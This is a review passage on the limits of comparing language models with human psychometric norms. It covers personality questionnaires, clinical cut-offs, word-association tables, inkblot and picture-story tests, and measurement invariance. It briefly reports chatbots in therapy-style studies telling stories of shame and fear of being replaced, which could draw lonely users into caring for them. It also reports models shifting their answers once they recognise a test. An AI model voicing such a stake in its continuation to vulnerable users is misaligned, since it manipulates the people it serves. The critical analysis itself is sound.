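Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, compared nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 603,322 people. Each model answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire five times in English and five times in Chinese. The human answers came from a public data set of about a million records, from which the researchers kept only those that had a valid answer to every item and were the only submission from their internet address. They measured how far each model's mean score was from the human mean, in human standard deviations. The models were most like people on extraversion. They generally scored higher than people on the other four traits, with the largest gaps for conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism).

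Shao and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and say they do not assume that people and models are psychologically equivalent. With 603,322 people in the sample, the human mean is very precise. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the standard error of the mean is 0.9/√603,322, or about 0.001 points. But a large sample of people who filled in a personality questionnaire online is not necessarily representative of humanity.

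The models also answered fewer items than the people did. Shao and colleagues included only people who had answered all 50 items, but they allowed a model to reply that an item did not apply to it. After up to five attempts per item, the models still gave no valid answer to about 18 percent of the items, and to 27 percent of those on emotional stability. The researchers averaged the valid answers. If a model answers "I am relaxed most of the time" but skips "I often feel blue", its score is based on fewer and perhaps easier statements than the human mean. Recomputing the human mean from only the items the model answered would make the comparison fairer. The model's average also combines answers in two languages, although switching to Chinese tended to raise extraversion and lower emotional stability.

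In November 2026, Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reported on a smaller study in which psychologists questioned seven models ten times each, in German, and compared them with 70 people. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. The 70 sets of model answers come from only seven respondents, two of which are versions of ChatGPT. Repeating the questions shows more precisely how these seven answer, but it adds little about models in general. A sample of 70 people is enough to detect a large average difference but too small to place a model in the top one percent, which would be less than one person. Still, the two studies agree on the direction despite using different questionnaires, languages and human samples, so it is fairly safe to say that the models tested tend to describe themselves more favourably than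 people do.

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, seem to contradict this. They gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian and report high neuroticism in almost all the models. But they calculated their profiles by rescaling each score to 0–100 between a minimum and a maximum, so "high" describes a position on the scale, not in a norm group. The studies also used different models, questionnaires and prompts, so both sets of findings may be correct for what they measured.

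When a test has correct answers, researchers often compare the percentages that models and people get right. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that ask, for example, what someone in a described situation probably feels or how best to handle another person's emotions. On average, the models chose the correct option 81 percent of the time, against 56 percent for people. The human figure comes from the developers' earlier trials of the tests, not from people tested alongside the models. The result shows that the models were better than the average member of those samples at picking the answers that the developers consider correct. Calculating a percentile would also require the spread of the human scores. The result does not show how well a model would handle a real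 quarrel, where there are no listed options to choose from.

### What a clinical cut-off assumes

Respondents to the GAD-7, a short clinical anxiety questionnaire, rate how often in the past two weeks they have been bothered by each of seven problems, such as being unable to stop worrying. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 to 21. Scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety.

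To choose a cut-off, developers give the questionnaire to people whom clinicians also interview, and compare the scores with the diagnoses. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who score at or above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of people without it who score below. Spitzer and colleagues, who published the GAD-7 in 2006, found that a cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity of 89 percent and a specificity of 82 percent.

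Neither figure tells us how likely a person with a high score is to have the disorder. That also depends on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has it:

P(disorder | positive) = prevalence × sensitivity / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 people have a disorder, and that a test for it has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent. Of the 100 people with the disorder, 90 test positive. Of the 900 without it, 90 also test positive. So only half of the 180 positive results are correct. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the odds of having the disorder from 1:9 to 1:1. With the same test, 90 percent of positive results would be correct in a clinic where half the patients have the disorder, but only about 8 percent would be in a population where 1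 percent have it.

We have no figures to put into this formula for a language model. Nobody knows what share of models has an anxiety disorder, or whether the question makes sense. Sensitivity and specificity are also unknown, because clinicians have no separate way to diagnose a model and check its score against the diagnosis. Using the human figures would assume that healthy and anxious models answer as healthy and anxious people do, which a researcher would first have to show.

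### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' questionnaire scores with human cut-offs after treating the chatbots as psychotherapy clients. They told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that each was the client and the researcher was the therapist. For up to four weeks, they asked each model about its early years, relationships, failures and hopes, using a list of questions for human therapists, and reassured it with sentences such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". They then gave it more than twenty questionnaires, either one item at a time or with all items in a single prompt. Anthropic's Claude refused the role of client and turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing.

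Grok and Gemini told elaborate stories in reply. Gemini compared its first training to waking up in a room with a billion televisions on, and described the people who rated its answers as strict parents. On several questionnaires, the models scored above the human cut-offs. The table gives scores for one version of each model. The first number in each cell comes from giving the model one item at a time, and the second from giving it the whole questionnaire at once.

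| Questionnaire and range | ChatGPT, extended thinking | Grok 4 Expert | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7, anxiety (0 to 21) | 12 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
| Penn State Worry Questionnaire (16 to 80) | 80 / 16 | 27 / 16 | 76 / 80 |
| Autism-Spectrum Quotient (0 to 50) | 31 / 13 | 25 / 24 | 38 / 33 |

ChatGPT's worry score fell from the highest possible to the lowest when it saw all the items together. Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often named the questionnaire in that condition and then reported few or no symptoms, while Gemini did not. The cut-offs therefore class ChatGPT as having moderate anxiety or none, depending on how the researcher presents the items.

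The label can also depend on which severity bands the researcher uses. Khadangi and colleagues start severe anxiety at 15 in their text but at 16 in the notes to their results table, so Gemini's score of 15 is severe by the first cut-off and moderate by the second. For depression, they used one scale for women who have recently given birth and another for elderly people. Gemini scored 22 out of 30 on the first and 24 out of 30 on the second. These scores would be cause for concern in a new mother or an elderly person, but Gemini is very unlike the people in either norm group.

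In a July 2026 revision, the researchers added an experiment that varied only the therapist's manner. They ran 100 sessions, each in a new conversation, with 25 for each of four styles. Every session ended with the GAD-7, given one item at a time.

| Therapist's style | Mean GAD-7 score | Share of sessions at moderate or severe levels |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
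| Neutral interview | 0.04 | 0% |
| Polite refusal of emotional involvement | 0.00 (24 sessions) | 0% |

The models recognised the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so recognition alone cannot explain the low scores. The experiment also makes it hard to read the high scores as reports of a lasting condition. An interviewer's manner may affect how openly people answer, but it can't change how they slept or worried during the previous fortnight. The researchers had rewritten questions about that period to ask the models about "recent interactions with users", but a model that starts a new conversation without a record of earlier ones cannot report on them.

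Khadangi and colleagues call the pattern "synthetic psychopathology", meaning descriptions of distress that researchers can reproduce and compare across systems. They describe the human cut-offs as an "interpretive metaphor" and do not claim that the models suffer, but they argue that the pattern goes beyond role-play. Across 525 sessions, they counted recurring themes such as training, evaluation, constraint and shame. The models' first answers contained 2.33 of these themes on average, whether or not the conversation later built on them. The themes also persisted when they replaced therapy with a performance review. The researchers infer that the models have a stable tendency to organise their self-descriptions around training and evaluation, and that the tone of the conversation determines whether the models use emotional or technical language.

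The researchers' own counts can be read less dramatically. With a warm therapist, the models' answers contained on average 1.78 emotional themes and 1.99 structural ones, such as training and limits. With a neutral interviewer, the structural themes rose to 2.54, but the emotional ones fell to 0.40. With both interviewers, the models mentioned their training and restrictions when asked about their past or their failings. This is hardly surprising, since these are facts about them and they have no childhood to describe. The emotional themes, which are what an anxiety questionnaire covers, depended on the interviewer. The researchers note that training data contain plenty of therapy blogs and trauma memoirs from which a model could build such a story. The questionnaire results are also inconsistent. All three models scored comparatively low on the Big Five trait of neuroticism, which includes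 proneness to worry, yet ChatGPT and Gemini scored at or near the maximum on the worry questionnaire.

Fedorinina and colleagues varied the temperature and ran the tests three times at each setting. Scores on the anxiety and depression scales were also the least stable, while personality scores barely changed. They measured instability by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which exaggerates it when scores are low. A model that scores 0, 1 and 2 on the GAD-7 has an instability of 100 percent, although none of its scores is near a cut-off. With scores of 9, 10 and 11, the instability is only 10 percent, but the model's label changes from mild to moderate between runs. Anyone who applies a cut-off to a model should therefore report how many runs fell on each side of it.

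The couch study's scores cannot answer the question in The Week's headline, *Can AI feel distress?* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, described a possible risk for people who turn to chatbots for mental health support. That risk could exist even if the cut-offs are not valid for models. If a lonely user is kind to a chatbot, it may say that it is ashamed and afraid of being replaced, and the user may start to look after it. Developers who test the same chatbot only in neutral interviews would record anxiety scores near zero and could miss this behaviour.

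## Frequency tables from many people and from one model

Word-association and inkblot tests are open-ended and have no correct answers, so testers judge an answer largely by how many other people gave it. Kent and Rosanoff (1910), in *A Study of Association in Insanity*, compiled frequency tables for this purpose at a state hospital in New York. They read 100 words aloud, beginning with "table", "dark" and "music", and asked people to answer each with the first word that came to mind. About half of their thousand respondents worked in the state's psychiatric hospitals. The others included professors, students, clerks, farmers and pupils of a New York school, and their ages ranged from eight to over eighty.

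The 100,000 answers filled 100 tables, one for each cue (the word that prompts the answer). 267 of the 1,000 people replied "chair" to "table", so that answer has a value of 26.7 percent. Most people gave one of a few common replies. For example, 800 people replied to "dark" with light, night, black, color, room, bright or gloomy, and only 70 gave a word that nobody else gave.

Kent and Rosanoff called an answer common if it appeared in the table even once, and individual if it did not. They classed grammatical variants of listed words as doubtful. They had first tried to classify answers by judgement, but working independently, they disagreed on 20 to 35 percent of cases. Logic did not help much either, because it could put "bath" and "water" in the same class as "bath" and "ink", a patient's answer, while the table gives 33.9 percent for the first pair and zero for the second.

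Individual answers made up 6.8 percent of the replies in the norm group and 26.8 percent of those from 247 psychiatric patients. Kent and Rosanoff calculated the first figure by comparing each person with the other 999, since otherwise every answer would have been in the table. An individual answer is about four times as probable from a patient, which makes it weak evidence of mental disease on its own. A few members of the norm group gave more than 30 percent individual answers, and according to the published summary of *A Study of Association in Insanity*, the test draws no sharp line between mental health and mental disease. Kent and Rosanoff left out 17 peculiar records from presumably normal people, some of whom they knew to be eccentric. This made the tables slightly more conventional than the people tested, though including those records would have raised the average only to about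 7.5 percent even if half the answers in them were individual.

Some rare answers have ordinary explanations that frequency tables don't record. One respondent answered "hammer" with a boy's name because a pupil at their school had the surname Hammer. Another answered "dark" with "barks", probably because they misheard the word as "dog".

### Many respondents or one

A human frequency table pools people who differ from each other. If pᵢ(r) is the probability that person i gives the answer r, and wᵢ is that person's share of the group, then the share of the group's answers that are r is, apart from sampling error:

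P(r) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(r)

Kent and Rosanoff's records show such a mixture. They picked out 49 people who tended to answer with opposites, 73 who tended to give synonyms or definitions, and 84 who tended to add a qualifying word, such as "yellow" for "butter". To "table", 51.0, 15.1 and 11.9 percent of these groups replied "chair". If the groups do not overlap, so did 27.8 percent of the other 794 people, and the weighted figures add up to the published one:

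0.049 × 51.0 + 0.073 × 15.1 + 0.084 × 11.9 + 0.794 × 27.8 = 26.7

The groups differed even more on "swift". In the first group, 61.2 percent replied "slow", compared with 2.7 percent in the second, so the overall figure of 19 percent doesn't represent either group.

A model's table usually comes from one system. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, gave three language models the roughly 12,000 cues from the Small World of Words, a large collection of English word associations in which about 100 people answered each cue. They prompted each model 100 times per cue and treated the repetitions as the counterpart of 100 participants. But every repetition used the same network and instructions, so the sum in the formula has only one term, and P(r) is the model's own probability of answering r.

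The same percentages can therefore arise in different ways. Suppose half the residents of one town always answer a cue with "sea" and the other half always answer "sand". In a second town, every resident is equally likely to give either answer. A model gives each word a probability of one half. All three produce the same table, but asking the same respondents again separates the first town from the other two. Everyone in the first town repeats their answer, while only about half the residents of the second do. The model also repeats its answer about half the time, so it resembles a single resident of the second town.

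In general, two probabilities need to be compared:

match between two answers from the same respondent = Σᵢ wᵢ Σᵣ pᵢ(r)²

match between answers from two different respondents = Σᵣ P(r)²

The first minus the second equals the variance of pᵢ(r) across respondents, summed over all answers. This difference is zero only if everyone has the same probabilities. For one model questioned in fresh conversations, it is zero whatever the percentages are, because there is only one respondent.

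Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, also used repeated human answers, but the answers were colours instead of words. People saw 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and clicked on the colour they most associated with each, choosing from 88. They did this twice for each word. A person's two choices tended to be closer to each other than to other people's choices, so the group's answers reflected real differences between individuals. Murthy and colleagues then tried to create similar groups from small open models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), by raising the temperature or adding different descriptions and texts to the prompt. None of these groups showed as much difference between individuals as the human group, and temperature had less effect than changes to the prompt.

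Researchers can also compare answers across related cues. Among people, someone who replies "hard" to "soft" is more likely than average to reply "slow" to "swift". A model that answers every cue in a new conversation cannot show this pattern, because its 17th answer to one cue has no connection with its 17th answer to another. A researcher could instead put all the cues into each conversation. If the model kept to opposites in some conversations and to definitions in others, it might be imitating different kinds of speaker, since its training data includes writing by many people, or it might just be continuing the pattern of its earlier answers.

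Researchers can also ask respondents why they gave an answer, which is how the hammer example was explained. This is less useful with a model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that a model's explanation of its reasoning is itself generated text and may be made up.

Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is an individual whose answers vary or a population from which each run draws one individual, and note that earlier studies have treated models both ways. A model trained on the writing of millions of people could give answers in roughly the same proportions as a population does. Its frequency table would then be a useful forecast of the human one, but the table would still not represent a hundred people with lasting differences.

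The distinction also changes what the standard error measures. With 100 answers and a share near one half, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. In a human table, that figure reflects how much the share would vary if other people had been recruited, while in a model's table it reflects only how much the share would vary if other words had been drawn from the same probabilities. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that counting repeated runs as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Lin also describes an experiment in which simulated participants failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", where the errors of many people cancel out when averaged. The simulated participants all drew on one body of knowledge, so their errors were not independent.

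### What people and models say to "beach"

Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, compared the human answers in the Small World of Words with those of three open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. They used 490 cues, prompted each model 100 times per cue at each of four temperatures, and analysed the first word of each reply. The first two columns of figures below are their results for the cue "beach" at a temperature of 1, and the last column is calculated from them.

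| Respondents | Share answering "sand" | Distinct answers | Average share of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 30 | 1.8% |
| Mistral | 49% | 17 | 3.2% |
| Llama | 31% | 4 | 23% |
| Qwen | 100% | 1 | none |

Mistral's rate for "sand" is within two points of the human rate, well within sampling error, but its other answers cover 16 words, compared with 29 for people. A researcher who checked only the most common answer would miss this difference. Llama gives "sand" less often than people do, yet its table is much narrower because only three other words make up the remaining 69 percent of its answers.

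Qwen's table looks the least like the human one, but Qwen agrees with individual people more often than they agree with each other. A randomly chosen person says "sand", and so matches Qwen, 47 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen people both say "sand" in 0.47² = 22 percent of cases. Their total chance of a match is between about 23 and 29 percent, depending on how the other answers are distributed over the 29 remaining words. Always giving the most popular answer matches the most individuals, but hardly any group of people answers this way.

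Some studies score models by their overlap with human answers. *The truth is no diaper* (2025) collected associations to 40 emotional words, including some in Slovene, and found the highest overlap with people for the largest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the paper, even overlap between human groups rarely exceeds 40 percent. A model's score needs to be compared with that baseline, and a low figure is not necessarily a poor result. A high figure also needs care, because a model can match or exceed the baseline by repeating the most common human answers. The same study found that people gave much more varied answers than the models.

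Rodriguez and colleagues therefore measure variability and typicality separately. Variability is the number of distinct first answers to a cue. Typicality begins with an answer's strength S, the share of people who gave it, and compares it with the other human answers to that cue:

standardised strength = (S − mean S) / standard deviation of S

The mean and standard deviation used to standardise strength come from the distinct human answers, each counted once. An answer that no person gave has a strength of zero. The model's typicality for a cue is the average standardised strength of all its answers to that cue, including repetitions.

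For "beach", the mean strength is 100/30 = 3.3 percent. If we assume that the people who did not say "sand" were spread evenly over the other words, the standard deviation is 8.1 points, and "sand" has a standardised strength of (47 − 3.3)/8.1, or about 5.4. Each of the other human answers has −0.2, and a word nobody gave has −0.4. Qwen always says "sand", so its typicality is 5.4, while people average 0.47 × 5.4 − 0.53 × 0.2, or about 2.4. A model with a typicality above the human figure gives popular answers more often than people do, so a higher score does not always mean that a model answers more like people.

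### What temperature changes

Rodriguez and colleagues report these averages over all 490 cues. Each cell shows the number of distinct answers per cue, followed by typicality. The corresponding human averages are 38.4 and 1.67.

| Temperature | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 / 1.62 | 1.5 / 2.07 | 1.1 / 2.60 |
| 1.0 | 14.5 / 1.50 | 6.8 / 1.81 | 1.4 / 2.56 |
| 1.5 | 24.6 / 0.97 | 16.5 / 1.41 | 1.8 / 2.52 |
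| 2.0 | 33.8 / 0.63 | 27.5 / 1.00 | 2.6 / 2.47 |

No setting matches people on both measures. At 0.3, Mistral has almost exactly the human typicality but gives only about three different words per cue. At 2, it gives nearly as many different words per cue as people do, but many of them are words that people rarely or never give. Its typicality therefore averages −0.34 when each distinct answer counts once, while the human average is zero by construction. Across all cues, Mistral used more distinct words at this setting than people did, 9,749 compared with 9,175.

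A higher temperature only evens out the probabilities that one model already has, so unlikely words become more common whether or not anyone would say them. It doesn't add the variety that comes from different people's lives, such as a hobby or a pupil called Hammer. This also explains why a higher temperature hardly changes Qwen's answers. If Qwen gives "sand" 10,000 times the probability of the next most likely word, a temperature of 2 reduces that ratio to its square root, 100, and nearly all of 100 runs will still produce "sand".

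Abramski and colleagues also found that people's answers varied much more than the models', but they did not report the temperature they used, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the temperature setting.

Averaging over cues can also make a model look typical when its answers to particular words are unusual. The typicality of human answers varies little from cue to cue, with a standard deviation of 0.60, compared with 2.03 for Qwen at a temperature of 1. For some cues, all three models score below zero.

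Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that Qwen behaves like a single "prototypical" person, and that the two smaller models are more like a group of individuals with their own peculiarities. The first description fits the data well. A frequency table can't establish the second, because one erratic respondent would also produce many different words. To show that Mistral contains something like individuals, a researcher would have to find differences between them that persist over several questions. It is also unclear whether size explains the contrast, as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest, because the three models come from different companies and differ in their training. In Murthy and colleagues' experiments, where all the models were the same size, those trained further on human or AI preferences usually showed less diversity than their counterparts without that training.

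The models' answers are closer to people's in other ways. For both, rare cues tend to produce more common words, and abstract cues tend to produce more concrete ones. But the number of different answers still affects the comparison. If each pair of cue and answer is counted once, people's answers are on average as frequent in ordinary text as the cues, while Qwen's are about 4.7 times as frequent as the cues. This is probably because a list of 38 human answers includes many uncommon words, while a list of one or two answers from Qwen does not.

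The pooled knowledge of many people may be useful in itself. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared large sets of human and model word associations. The human set covered the widest vocabulary, even though it contained fewer answers, and it better predicted separate ratings of how emotional or concrete words are. The models' associations contained some of the same information, so their tables are not arbitrary, but adding more answers from the same model did not make up for the missing variety.

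### How an inkblot answer becomes a score

The Rorschach test shows a respondent ten symmetrical inkblots, one at a time, and asks what each might be. The examiner then goes back over the answers and asks where the respondent saw each thing and what made it look that way. *The Legacy of Hermann Rorschach and His Inkblots* explains that Rorschach distinguished answers based on the whole blot from those based on a detail, and noted the role of form, colour and movement. The American psychologist John Exner later combined several scoring approaches into the Comprehensive System.

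In this system, the coder first records the location: the whole blot (W), a commonly used detail (D), a rarely used detail (Dd) or the white space (S). The coder then records the determinants, the features that led to the answer, which include form (F), human movement (M), animal movement (FM), colour and shading. The coder also records the content, such as a person, an animal or an object. If someone sees the whole blot as two people dancing, the coder records W, M and a human content code.

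Form quality, the fit between an answer and the shape of the blot, depends on frequency tables. According to *How Reliably Can Examiners Make Form Quality (FQ) Judgments*, Exner based his tables on 7,500 records with 162,427 responses. An object counted as ordinary if it appeared in at least 2 percent of the records, or 150, at the same location, either the whole blot or a commonly used detail. For rarely used details, the threshold was 50 people. Less frequent objects counted as unusual if they fitted the outline and as minus, or distorted, if they did not. A separate list contains the popular responses, which are especially common answers to a particular card. Like Kent and Rosanoff's tables, these lists depend on who supplied the answers. Shaffer, Erdberg and Meyer discuss popular responses in Japan separately in their introduction to a set of international samples.

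Examiners need the tables because their own judgement is unreliable. In the same form-quality study, 21 trained graduate students classified 86 objects without looking them up. They agreed with the published classification, from a later system that also takes ratings of fit into account, in only 58.5 percent of cases. Seven of them called a flower on one card distorted, although the table lists it as ordinary. (One of the study's authors earns royalties from the later system's manual.)

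Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust the resulting scores. *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, a critique from 1996, objected that nobody had adequately demonstrated agreement between coders for most scores, that important scores were of doubtful validity, and that much of the supporting research was unpublished. Critics also disputed Exner's norms. In one sample of non-patients, an average of 51 percent of answers had conventional form, compared with 79 percent in the norms, so healthy people looked seriously disturbed by comparison. In *Evidence to Correct Misperceptions About Rorschach Norms*, Meyer replied that the criteria for coding form quality had changed over time, and that non-clinical samples from around the world looked only somewhat less healthy than Exner's.

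Some scores have better support than others. *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion* reports that a critic had called for a moratorium on the test in clinics and courts, but said after a large review of the evidence that this demand no longer applied to a group of cognitive scores. The form-quality study cites the same review as finding correlations of nearly 0.5 between form-quality scores and outside criteria such as diagnoses. This support does not automatically extend to interpretations of a respondent's relationships or emotional life, which are what researchers have mostly looked for in models.

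### Three models and ten inkblots

In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) gave all ten cards to three models that can process images. They tested each model once, through its public interface with default settings.

| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Whole blot | 13 (87%) | 9 (90%) | 4 (20%) |
| Common detail | 2 (13%) | 1 (10%) | 16 (80%) |
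| Human movement | 7 (47%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
| Pure colour | 1 (7%) | 0 | 5 (25%) |

GPT-4o answered the standard question, "What might it be?" Grok and Gemini gave codable answers only after Csigó and Cserey asked them to respond "as a human test-taker" and to say what the picture reminded them of. The table therefore compares one model's default answers with two models' portrayals of a person. Each model took the test only once, so it is also impossible to separate differences between the models from differences between runs. The two researchers coded the answers together by consensus and did not test how well independent coders would agree.

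They conclude that the models' answers deviated from typical human patterns, but they tested no people and calculated none of the system's summary scores. For a rough comparison, human records in the form-quality study averaged 9.6 whole-blot and 10.7 common-detail answers. Grok's nine whole-blot answers are ordinary by that standard, but they make up 90 percent of its total because it gave almost no detail answers. Grok gave ten answers to ten cards, so it may have assumed that each card needed one reply. A clinician might read such a high share in a person as a sign of overgeneralising, but in a chatbot it may depend on how many answers the prompt seems to request. Repeating the test with a request for two or three answers per card would help check this.

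Csigó and Cserey cite one human norm that allows a direct comparison. Among healthy people, 83 percent see at least one cooperative human action, such as two figures dancing. All three models also gave answers with cooperative themes. This matches the usual human result, but it is weak evidence because a system that describes pictures in a friendly way would probably give such answers too.

### Why the reading of a movement answer does not carry over

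Human-movement answers are among the most important in the Rorschach test. The blot is motionless, so the movement must come from the person looking at it. Csigó and Cserey describe a theory that people draw on memories of their own movements and on the brain's representation of the body. Some Rorschach specialists therefore take these answers as signs of empathy and of the ability to imagine other minds. They infer a bodily sense of movement from the words "two people dancing", and then infer from that sense how the person relates to others.

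A model has no body from which to take such a sensation, so the first step fails, but it can produce the same words in other ways. People who caption pictures of two facing figures often describe what the figures are doing, and a model trained on such captions can apply the same phrases to a symmetrical blot. Developers also train chatbots to give engaging replies, which favours a scene over a plain list of shapes. The training data may also include published descriptions of the famous blots. GPT-4o's seven movement answers are therefore no evidence that it has more empathy than Gemini, which gave one. They could equally reflect different training or a different style of description.

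The same applies to other clinical interpretations. All three models ended their answers by asking the examiner questions, such as what the examiner saw in the blot. Csigó and Cserey note that persistent questions of this kind could suggest dependence in a human patient, but many chatbots ask them of everyone. Two models softened an aggressive image by offering a peaceful alternative. A clinician might call this a defence mechanism, but Csigó and Cserey suggest that the companies' safety rules may explain it. GPT-4o mentioned childhood stories, and Grok described folding painted paper at school. These passages are invented, though a person who said the same would probably be telling the truth.

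Even the frequency tables lose some of their meaning when the respondent is a model. If many people independently see a bat in the same blot, the shape probably does look like a bat, and a new respondent who sees one is probably perceiving it accurately. A model might give the same answer because it has read that people see a bat there. The answer's form quality would still be coded as ordinary, but that code would not show that the model had interpreted the shape correctly. Csigó and Cserey recommend repeated tests, newly made blots and a human comparison group, and say the answers are not evidence of an "inner world".

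### Stories about pictures

Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026), in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, point out that a model's questionnaire answers may depend on the wording of the items. They used the Thematic Apperception Test instead, in which respondents make up a story about an ambiguous picture. The test is projective, meaning that people's stories are supposed to reveal their own wishes and conflicts. A free-form story also gives a researcher more to analyse than a number from 1 to 5.

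Fifteen models each wrote 63 stories, three for each combination of seven pictures and three versions of the instructions. Four models then rated the stories from 1 to 7 on eight scales. On 90 stories with published expert ratings, they had differed from the experts by about 0.6 points on average, and their rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.60 to 0.68. The stories averaged above 6 for complex characters, a coherent sense of self and an understanding of why people act as they do. The lowest averages, between 4.9 and 5.5, were for handling aggression, self-esteem and moral commitment.

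Dzega and colleagues handled repetition better than the inkblot study, but they had no human comparison group for the stories either. Writing skill can explain many of the high scores. Newer and larger models generally scored higher, with GPT-5 at 6.7 overall and Llama 3.2 at 5.1. Two of the scales on which the models did best also correlate with measures of intelligence in people. All four raters, including GPT-5, were among the fifteen writers, so they may have favoured stories like their own. Dzega and colleagues suggest that the lower aggression scores may reflect safety training, but they acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish this from an inability to portray aggression well.

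The models scored lowest on two pictures that people also tend to score lower on: one of a figure huddled on the floor beside a gun, and one of a silhouette against a bright window. But a story about a gun is likely to include danger or despair whoever writes it. The lower scores therefore show that the models take the content of the pictures into account, but not that they project inner conflicts onto them.

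In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 28 new scenes, 13 inkblots and 97 unfinished sentences, because existing blots and pictures may be in models' training data. They argue that an ambiguous picture hides the purpose of the test, so a model is less likely to give the most socially acceptable answer. Instead of testing models in their default state, they had each model play a character with a known personality or a known level of depression and suicide risk, then checked whether the test recovered it. Questionnaires were better at recovering personality. For depression, the new tests identified the right level in 20 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the model that interpreted the answers, compared with 13 percent for a questionnaire.

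With 15 characters in the depression test, those percentages mean three to six correct results for the new tests and two for the questionnaire. There were four levels, so random guessing would get about four right, and six or more about 15 percent of the time. The claim that the new tests resist social pressure has a similar weakness. When the researchers told the models they were in a job interview or a confidential counselling session, the suicide questionnaire's scores mostly moved in the healthy direction. The new tests' scores for suicide and depression showed no consistent shift across the interpreting models, but their agreement with the scores from the neutral condition was close to zero or negative on the kappa scale, where zero means chance agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the small sample, but a test that assigned risk levels at random would also show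 no consistent bias.

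## Whether the same score measures the same thing

Two respondents can get the same score on a test even if the trait it is meant to measure affects only one respondent's answers. Psychologists face this problem whenever they translate a questionnaire or give it to a new group, such as teenagers or patients. Before comparing the groups' scores, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same trait in the same way in each group. Anyone who compares a language model's score with human norms is assuming that this also holds between people and models.

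### Equal answers at equal trait levels

In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues use a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. A test is measurement invariant if, for every trait level and every group,

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

X is the answer to an item, and F is its distribution, which gives the probability of each option. For a test to be invariant, knowing a respondent's group must not help us predict their answer once we know their trait level. The groups may still differ on average. If nurses are more agreeable than lawyers, they will score higher on an invariant test, but an equally agreeable nurse and lawyer will have the same chance of choosing each option.

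To check this, researchers usually return to the simple model that connects each item with the trait:

X = a + b × trait + error

Here a is the baseline, also called the intercept, and b is the loading. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.8 for people on some extraversion item, and the trait runs from 1 to 5. A person with a trait level of 3 then answers 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 on average. Now suppose a = 3.4 and b = 0 for a language model. The model also averages 3.4, but it would do so at any level of extraversion. The table adds a second imaginary model, with a higher baseline than people but the same loading.

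| Trait level | Person (a = 1, b = 0.8) | First model (a = 3.4, b = 0) | Second model (a = 1.8, b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

To get from a person's average answer back to their trait level, we subtract a and divide by b, so 3.4 becomes (3.4 − 1) / 0.8 = 3. We can't do this for the first model because its b is zero. Its answer is equally probable at every trait level, so the likelihood ratio between any two levels is 1 and we learn nothing about the trait, however closely the score matches the human one.

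The second model answers 3.4 at a trait level of 2, so applying the human formula would overestimate its extraversion by one point. Models of this kind could still be compared with each other, because a difference of 0.8 in their answers corresponds to one point of the trait, as it does for people.

Researchers test for invariance in steps. Configural invariance requires the same items to go with the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. The second model passes the metric step but fails the scalar one, which is needed to compare a score with human norms. At each step, researchers fit the item model to both groups at once, force the relevant numbers to be equal, and check whether the fit is clearly worse than when they can differ.

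Sometimes only one item distorts the score. An item shows differential item functioning when respondents from two groups answer it differently despite having the same level of the trait. A chatbot might disagree with "I like to go to parties," for example, because it has no body. If this lowers its answer by 2 points on a ten-item scale, its average falls by 0.2 points, or about a fifth of the human standard deviation for extraversion. Researchers can drop the item, but only if they know that enough of the others work the same way in both groups. If all ten items shift by the same amount, comparing them with each other will not reveal the problem.

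### What factor studies have found

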